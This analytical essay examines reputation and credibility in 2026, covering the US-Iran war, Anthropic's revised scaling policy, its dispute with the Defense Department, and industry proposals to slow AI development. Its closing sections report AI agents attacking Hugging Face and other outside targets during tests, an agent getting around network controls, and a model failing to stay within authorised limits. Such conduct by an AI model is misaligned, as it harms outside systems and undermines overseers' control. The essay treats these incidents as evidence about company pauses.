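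The foundation published its article on 26 March, less than four weeks into the war. It cautioned that the full consequences for America's reputation were not yet clear, but noted that polls already showed fairly strong opposition among Americans. On Schwartz's theory, the war could therefore make it harder for Washington to deter adversaries, even if Trump had started it partly to improve deterrence.

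By December the conditions for weariness were partly in place. In February Trump had invited Iranians to overthrow their government, though by December he said he was not seeking regime change. The Defense Department put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November, and high fuel prices had made the war expensive for people who took no part in it. American deaths were few compared with Vietnam. It is debatable whether the United States had few direct interests at stake, given Iran's nuclear programme and the importance of Gulf oil. The war had not yet ended, in defeat or otherwise.

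There are also signs of the first step. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, in an election many people saw partly as a verdict on the war. Days later, he told CNN that new attacks on Iran were "highly unlikely" if it made progress in the talks (Salem 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). The timing fits the theory, but Trump had also called off attacks in the spring, months before the election.

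The second step requires evidence that foreign governments noticed the weariness and changed their expectations. The closest thing to such evidence came on 1 December, when Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, Iran's chief negotiator, threatened to make the blockade too costly for the United States to be worth continuing. The threat makes sense only if he thought Americans would give way under enough economic pressure. But he could have thought so before the war, and he had good reason to sound confident.

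Trump was still enforcing the blockade, which put fewer Americans at risk than a ground war would. Pfundstein Chamberlain distinguishes willingness to start military action from willingness to bear losses. In 2026 the United States showed that it was very willing to start military action, but observers who doubted its willingness to bear losses had little reason to change their minds. Weariness might make a future president reluctant to attack another Middle Eastern government but no less willing to defend a treaty ally. Schwartz's theory is more useful for predicting the direction of the change than how far it would spread from one kind of war to another.

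### Empty arsenals

A country can also lose credibility by using up its weapons. According to Mint, the war reduced American stockpiles and exposed the limits of American power. Allies who had worried about Washington's intentions since Trump's return now worried about its capabilities as well. Officials in allied and adversary countries were asking whether the United States could still win decisively if it had to fight in Europe, the Middle East and Asia at once.

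The same act can push resolve and capability in opposite directions. Suppose observers think there is an 80% chance that the United States is willing to defend a partner, and a 90% chance that it is able to if it tries. The chance of an effective defence is then 72%. If a war raises the first figure to 85% but uses so many missiles that the second falls to 70%, the chance drops to about 60%. Supporters of the war could truthfully say it had improved the country's reputation for resolve, even though the partner was less safe.

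Whether allies doubt American capability or American resolve also affects how a government should respond. New missiles would restore capability without another display of force, whereas another war to demonstrate resolve would use up more missiles. Someone who attributes every allied doubt to Trump's broken deadlines would therefore recommend the wrong remedy. The Taiwanese poll of April 2026 is ambiguous in the same way, since many respondents may have doubted American strength rather than resolve.

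### The president or the country

Kinzinger argued that the next president would inherit the damage from 2026 from Trump. In 1982, Robert Jervis asked whether observers who watch a president act boldly learn only about him or also about his successors. More than thirty years later, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth found in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that researchers still had no systematic answer. They sampled 42 prominent works on reputation and judged that 69% treated it as belonging to the country and 21% as belonging to the leader.

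Renshon and his co-authors measured reputation as the difference between the chance that an actor will stand firm now if it stood firm before and the chance that it will if it backed down before. They varied whether the earlier crisis happened under the current leader or a different one. If the record still matters after a change of leader, at least part of the reputation belongs to the country. Any additional effect when the leader is the same belongs to the leader.

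They ran two survey experiments. One described a conflict between countries A and B, and the other described a detailed, realistic confrontation between the United States and Iran, based on a Brookings Institution war game. In both, with nearly identical results, respondents drew very large inferences from a country's past behaviour even when a different leader had been responsible, and larger ones when the leader was the same. The leader's effect on these inferences was about half the size of the country's.

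These proportions imply that a new leader inherits about two-thirds of the reputation. If a retreat lowered expectations of firmness by 30 percentage points while the same president was in office, about 20 points of that drop would remain under the next one. That gives Kinzinger some support. It also fits with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo finding no clear difference after changes of leader, since a loss of one-third would be hard to detect in their data.

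But the share varies. Renshon and colleagues argue that reputations attach most to whoever has the most influence over the decision, and in their experiments the leader's record mattered more when the leader was more powerful. Trump made and withdrew his threats personally, often on social media. On 7 April his press secretary said that only the president knew where things stood and what he would do. Foreign governments therefore had good reason to treat the pattern as his. How far they should expect it to continue under his successor also depends on how similar successive American presidents tend to be, which the experiments deliberately held constant.

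Renshon and his co-authors studied members of the public, and they expect the effect on leaders to be larger if leaders reason more carefully when the stakes are high.

Danielle Lupton gives individual leaders a larger role in her book *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), which combines survey experiments with archival research. She argues that new leaders acquire reputations separate from those of their predecessors and their countries. Their early statements and actions matter most, because observers judge later behaviour against the expectations these create, and leaders who talk tough and then fail to act do their reputations particular harm. If she is right, Trump's successor will have a brief chance to make a different impression and should avoid opening with threats he or she may not carry out. Trump had been president for almost five years in all when he made his promise to the protesters,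 so foreign governments already had a long record to judge it by.

Leaders' decisions at home can also affect their reputation abroad. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, open with Ronald Reagan's 1981 decision to fire 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, which an aide to the speaker of the House later said had impressed Soviet officials. The paper argues that a domestic decision affects a leader's international reputation when the losses involved resemble those of war and the leader cares a great deal about the issue compared with foreign policy. The second condition matters because a weak leader may fight abroad just to look strong. A ruler facing a revolution is trying to survive, not to impress foreigners, so his behaviour is better evidence of what he is like.

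Goldfien and his co-authors tested this with a conjoint experiment that varied a leader's past choices at home and abroad and asked participants how likely the leader was to stand firm in a future crisis. Violently suppressing protests raised expectations of firmness as much as fighting in an earlier crisis did. Staging a coup and bargaining hard over health care also raised them, and the three domestic choices together had a larger effect than fighting. A second experiment again found that choices mattered more when the losses were more like those of war and the stakes for the leader were higher, but no single domestic choice there was as informative as an international crisis.

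On this evidence, Iran's crackdown in January may have given foreign governments some indication of how its rulers would act in the war that followed. Rulers willing to kill thousands of their own citizens to stay in power were unlikely to reopen the strait to spare others from bombing. But Khamenei died in the first strikes, so anyone who drew that inference would have had to decide whether it also applied to his son.

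## Anthropic in 2026: one safety commitment dropped, one restriction kept

In the week before the Iran war began, the AI company Anthropic dropped one safety commitment and kept another. On 24 February 2026 it replaced a policy that had committed it to pausing development if it could not make its models safe enough. Two days later it refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, although the government had threatened to cut it off from military customers.

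Most of the evidence so far has concerned governments' willingness to fight. The main question here is whether a company keeps its promises when they become expensive. In 2026 Anthropic dropped one safety commitment and kept one restriction, so anyone who judged it by either decision alone would have predicted the other wrongly.

### What the scaling policy promised

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out in advance when the company would need stricter safeguards before going further, for example if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI,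 the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if the safeguards for the next level of capability were not ready.

The second version of the policy had an exception, which the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

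Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps a commitment to delay only in certain situations:

| Situation | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
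| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, unless the exception applies | No commitment to delay |

The new commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead and whether its rivals' safeguards are strong, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken these commitments.

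Anthropic has replaced the general commitment with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve.

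The reports, the reviews and the two conditional delays are all commitments, so Mowshowitz goes too far when he concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". But none of them would stop Anthropic in a close race with a careless rival, which is when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

### The case for dropping the commitment

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If it stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, defended the change on these grounds.

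In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that parts of the old policy had not worked as planned. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The federal government had done little about AI safety, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models could need.

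Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the commitments, argued for the change. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky considers making specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

Whether a pause would help depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose a pause by Anthropic would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, because its models would no longer add to the danger. If a careless rival then took the lead and raised the chance by two points, the pause would do harm. If the rival would have taken the same risks anyway, the pause would help, and even more if competition from Anthropic had been making the rival hurry. Nobody knows these numbers, so the argument justifies an exception for some races more clearly than it justifies dropping the general commitment.

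### The case that the promise mattered

Mowshowitz's complaint is mostly about trust. He thinks people relied on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them makes future coordination harder, among AI companies and between companies and governments. This is a reputation argument about reliability. One implication is that other developers would be slower to believe Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when he called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026.

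Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep a bad promise for its own sake. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change before it needed the extra freedom. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still be held accountable. Habryka also thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, though not because of the policy.

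Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that the idea helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. So the policy influenced others, but this does not show that they relied on it, because a company can copy a policy without believing that its author will stick to it. Evidence of reliance would be someone who acted on the belief that Anthropic would pause, such as an engineer who took a job there for that reason or a legislator who saw less need for a law.

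Mowshowitz has a better argument from Anthropic's account. The company credits the old policy with pushing its staff to develop stronger safeguards. If that happened because breaking the commitment seemed damaging, then a roadmap that the company can revise should have less effect. Anthropic expects that grading itself in public will create the pressure instead. By 2 April it had met two of the roadmap's goals, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). One was to launch some research projects and the other was to complete an internal report. Neither shows what the company would do if a goal meant delaying a profitable model.

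### Was it a promise?

Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and had revised it three times before February 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that the company had technically reserved the right to drop the commitment. On the narrowest reading, Anthropic had promised only to follow whichever version was in force and to announce any changes, and it did both.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the phrase "public commitment". When Anthropic made the policy more flexible in 2024, it said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic might revise the details but not that central commitment. The exception for careless rivals did qualify the commitment, but it was worded as an emergency measure, whereas Version 3.0 makes rivals' behaviour a normal part of the decision.

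The dispute resembles the one over Khrushchev's ambiguous 1958 ultimatum. A reputation for reliability depends on what observers think the actor promised. Observers who read Anthropic's policy as a promise therefore learned much more about the company's honesty from the revision than those who read it as a statement of current plans.

In signalling terms, the original policy was Anthropic's attempt to tie its own hands, but no law or contract penalised breaking it. The company also had the right to revise the policy, which was less damaging than breaking it. Revising it still did some damage, because most of the press reported that Anthropic was abandoning its core safety promise.

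Anthropic's earlier compliance had also been weak evidence of what it would do under pressure. In May 2025 it introduced the stricter safeguards that its policy required for its newer models, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said the costs were reasonable, so a company with only a moderate interest in safety might have done the same. That month it also narrowed the security standard for those models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until 2026, observers had seen the company keep a less demanding part of its promise, slightly weakened, but had not seen it pause.

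### The restrictions that Anthropic kept

The Defense Department had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

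Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but not these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February, the day the new scaling policy took effect, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until the evening of the 27th to accept. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services. He was therefore threatening either to label Anthropic a danger to national security or to treat it as essential to national security.

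Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

The government's basic argument is that elected leaders should control the armed forces. The government-technology news site MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that this authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. He also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to enforce its own moral views.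 A military that depends on a supplier has good reason to worry about this, whatever the supplier's intentions.

The penalty went well beyond choosing another supplier, however, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts under two different laws:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend a parallel designation under the second law |
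| 27 August | District court in California | Found most of the measures unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one |

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not reach or change a model once the department had installed it. It argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the department had given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance while the same restrictions were in force. She did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic.

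The Washington court saw the risk differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into the model. He held that, under the law in this case, the company's actions mattered regardless of its motives.

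The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since she had applied a different law. But it rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports, so the two courts disagree about the government's motive. The department may keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it for military work, while other agencies may still use it.

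On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

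### What the refusal signalled

By refusing, Anthropic risked losing the $200 million agreement and, if the government carried out its threat, far more. A less committed company might have avoided that risk. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

How much a signal reveals depends on the loss the sender expected at the time. Suppose Anthropic thought the measures would cost it $3 billion but saw only a one-in-five chance that the courts would uphold them. Its expected loss was then $600 million, which is still a lot to risk for two restrictions. Amodei may also have doubted that Hegseth would impose the measures, since Hegseth had just praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities".

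The refusal could also benefit Anthropic by pleasing employees who had joined because of its views on safety, and by reassuring customers who did not want the government to dictate how their AI supplier behaved. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations. A company might also refuse because it feared being blamed if its model killed the wrong people. These motives are compatible with sincere concern about surveillance and weapons, but each makes the refusal weaker evidence of that concern.

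Even if the concern was entirely sincere, it is only weak evidence that Anthropic would pause development. Refusing the department's terms put revenue at risk but left Anthropic free to keep building better models, whereas a pause would also risk its position in the industry. An observer could therefore believe that Anthropic would give up billions of dollars for a principle but doubt that it would let a rival overtake it.

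Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause partly because restraint by one developer achieves little if others carry on. The same argument could apply to its military restrictions, since the department had other suppliers and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break. Anthropic can answer that it refused to take part in something wrong, and to sell a product for a task the product could not do safely. Those reasons do not depend on what anyone else does, so other developers can learn little from the refusal about whether Anthropic would hold back in a race, where by its own account the behaviour of others matters a great deal.

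Employees and customers might have admired the refusal, while defense officials saw a supplier they could not rely on in a war. If Mercer's theory applies to companies at all, it predicts that the officials would blame an unwelcome refusal on Anthropic's character, as Hegseth did when he accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". It also predicts that people who welcomed the refusal would attribute it to circumstances, such as the publicity, and give Anthropic less credit for it.

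### The government's reputation

Lin found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. If she is right, the government had the clearest reputation argument. In the chain-store model, the Defense Department was the defender, and its suppliers were the challengers who might demand restrictions of their own. Punishing Anthropic meant losing a product the department valued, but it might persuade every other supplier to accept "all lawful uses".

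There is some evidence that other companies drew a lesson, since trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. It is harder to show that this fear changed any company's behavior. OpenAI's agreement is not good evidence that it did, because the agreement came so soon after the designation, and the company had presumably been negotiating for some time and had its own reasons to want the business.

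The government also weakened its own example. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the department kept using Claude to support the bombing of Iran. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. A supplier watching this might have concluded that the government would forgive a lot if the product was useful enough. That is close to Press's view that current interests count for more than past behaviour.

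A threat needs an assurance that complying will avert the penalty, and the government undermined that assurance in court. Hegseth had implied that Anthropic could escape the penalty by agreeing to his terms, but the government's lawyers later argued that the company might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms would not have been enough. If suppliers believe that agreeing won't protect them, they have less reason to give way next time.

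### Customers, staff and money

Most of the evidence for measurable consequences comes from Anthropic's own statements to the court. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about associating with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began and that the company was still speaking freely. Lin attributed this to her injunction, which had suspended most of the penalties.

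In the court record, the estimate of billions in lost revenue is a forecast that assumes all the measures take effect, including the ban on unrelated business with contractors. But CNA reported it in October as money that Anthropic said it had already lost.

These figures are also very weak evidence about the effect of reputation. A defense contractor that dropped Claude in March was obeying an order or preparing for one, and would have done so whatever it thought of Anthropic's character. The effect of reputation would show up in voluntary choices, such as a hospital choosing Claude because it trusted Anthropic more, or a researcher turning down a job there because the company had changed its policy.

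The timing makes even those choices hard to interpret. Myrick and Marble could compare opinion before and after the fall of Kabul because no other big event coincided with it. Within four days, Anthropic revised its policy, defied the government and was penalized for defying it. A rise in job applications in March could mean that people admired the refusal and had not noticed the revision, or that they noticed both and cared more about the refusal. It could also reflect a better model or higher pay.

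Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Because they work for rivals, their support suggests that the refusal mattered to people Anthropic might want to hire. But they may have been defending their own freedom to argue about AI safety, and signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs.

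### Do AI companies keep their safety pledges?

Other companies have weakened their commitments too. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. No company scored above a C+, and the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). WBUR describes the companies as retreating quietly, but Anthropic published both its revised policy and its reasons for the change.

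In the index's 2025 editions, outside experts gave each company letter grades in six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing. The grades do not directly measure whether companies keep their word, so a company that had promised almost nothing and kept every promise could still get a poor grade.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, addressed the question more directly. It used a detailed scoring guide based on eight pledges from 2023 to grade what 16 companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. For protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%. Because the researchers could count only public information, a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would have scored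 zero on that pledge. Low scores therefore show that outsiders cannot verify the promises, which is a problem for a company's reputation even when it has kept them.

In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of safety evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, which might have led those tests to understate what its models could do. It judged the risk minimal. The disclosure counts in favour of Anthropic's honesty, but outsiders could not tell whether it had reported every lapse. Under Version 3.0, a third party will check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

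A company can also improve any compliance score by promising less. Anthropic says that it could have kept its old policy by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that it chose to change the policy openly because loose definitions would have gone against its purpose. Anthropic would have done better on a simple count of broken promises if it had used the loose definitions.

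## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development: whose promise would be believed?

In the second half of 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that AI development needed to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that no company could risk slowing down alone. Each would slow down only if it believed that its rivals would too, and governments face the same problem with each other. A reputation for reliability could help, but how much depends on what a company would gain by cheating.

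In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. In what game theorists call an assurance game, it would rather slow down as long as its rival does, because it values the extra safety more than the lead it could gain by cheating. These payoffs, for a company with one rival, are only illustrative:

| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
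| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The company slows down and its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| The company races and its rival slows down | 2 | 4 |

Let p be the chance that the rival keeps a promise to slow down. In the assurance game, slowing down is worth 3p and racing is worth 1 + p, so the company should slow down if p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing down is still worth 3p but racing is worth 1 + 3p, so the company has no reason to slow down even if the rival has a perfect reputation.

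More rivals make trust harder. If a company has three rivals and each is 80% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, there is a 51% chance that all three will do so. A fourth such rival lowers the chance that all will to 41%, below the threshold.

The actors' records made their promises harder to believe. Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause in February. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The US government, which would have to support any international agreement, had twice attacked Iran during diplomatic efforts.

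### From the employees' letter to the Shenzhen summit

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its statement that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet and made no promises themselves.

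On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access to check whether they were following their safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

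On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Each signatory company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the document "morally binding", although nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also lets companies choose different auditors and testing methods.

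None of the four layers of control covers the pace of development, so a company could develop AI as fast as it liked without breaking the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

By November Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. He gave no test for deciding when that point had been reached, so outsiders can judge this promise only by the company's reputation. Mowshowitz made much the same complaint on 2 December in *On Dario's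 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying he did not see why Amodei was confident that Anthropic would notice the danger and then stop.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI safety, but not to slow AI development. In September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described planned exchanges on testing models before release and keeping them under human control. He did not say whether the channel for reporting incidents was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

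Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but this is doubtful. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI risks, which is a request rather than an agreement. The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

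### Does visible restraint make later promises believable?

Supporters of these steps argue that a company's public restraint will make later agreements easier to believe. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices at one company lead others to match them. He writes that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy", and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, similarly said the White House accord should give people "more confidence" in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

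Much of Amodei's argument does not depend on anyone believing Anthropic's promises. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Because the companies compete for staff, a rival could copy a practice even if it expected Anthropic to drop it next year. Mowshowitz worries that candidates will praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

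The reputational part of the argument works only if rivals conclude from Anthropic's restraint that it keeps its promises, expect it to keep a promise to slow down, and slow down themselves as a result. OpenAI matched Amodei's evaluator pledge soon after he made it, which is some evidence of an effect. But OpenAI had its own reasons to admit evaluators after the Hugging Face attack. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) also reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been in talks since the summer about an industry body to test models.

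The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a reputation earned by keeping one commitment carries over to another, as it was for Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms. A company can let in evaluators without falling behind, but slowing development might let a rival take the lead, so keeping the first promise may not show that the company would keep the second.

### Does slowing down signal weakness?

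Opponents of a slowdown say it would give China the lead. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in response to Amodei's essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, and gives this as one reason to reject a full pause.

These are claims about capability rather than reputation, because the harm would occur even if nobody drew any conclusion about the actor's character. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and halves its pace for a year while China continues at full speed. The American lead would shrink to three months even if Chinese leaders' view of American resolve did not change.

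That calculation also has a weak point, because it assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls and protection against the theft or copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, slower American progress would slow them too. This is a dispute about how technology spreads, and evidence about reputations can't resolve it.

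*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports a different objection from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. He calls the push for regulation "regulatory capture" and has pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead in the market. If he is right, a leading company's call for a slowdown is poor evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about profit might make the same call.

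Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $2 trillion, which gave it another reason to look responsible. But the proposal was not obviously good for business. Markets around the world fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay as investors considered what a slowdown would do to the economy.

In a truly reputational version of the argument, Chinese leaders would take an American slowdown as a sign of timidity and press harder elsewhere, for example over Taiwan. The first public Chinese reaction does not fit this. The *Global Times*, as quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". It portrayed the Americans as scheming to stay ahead, which is nearly the opposite of losing their nerve. The newspaper may not reflect what Chinese leaders think, but its reaction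 is at least evidence that a call for restraint does not automatically look weak.

Transfer would also be difficult, because the United States has kept competing while it talks about safety. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Chinese officials who wanted to judge American resolve over technology could look at those rules rather than infer it from what Anthropic or OpenAI did with a training run. It is also unclear what effect a reputation for timidity would have on China, which already has strong reasons to catch up.

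But the chip rules create a problem for assurance. If Chinese leaders think the United States will use any slowdown to extend its lead, they have little reason to join one, even if they trust American promises about safety.

### What the companies' pauses revealed

In August and September OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a delay to its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. The Press Trust of India reported that, after a further incident on 20 September, OpenAI said it would stop most training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported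 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Act | What outsiders could see | What it cost | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Its own announcements | A few weeks of training | It had to secure its systems after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic's August pause | Its own post | Several weeks of some training and testing | Its models had also attacked outside targets during tests |
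| OpenAI's September pause | Its own statement | Possibly a lot, since it set no end date | An agent had got around its network controls |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | No release when customers expected one | Sales, and ground lost to rivals | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| Admitting evaluators | The terms of access and any published findings | Staff time and the risk of leaks or embarrassment | It could reassure investors and head off stricter laws |

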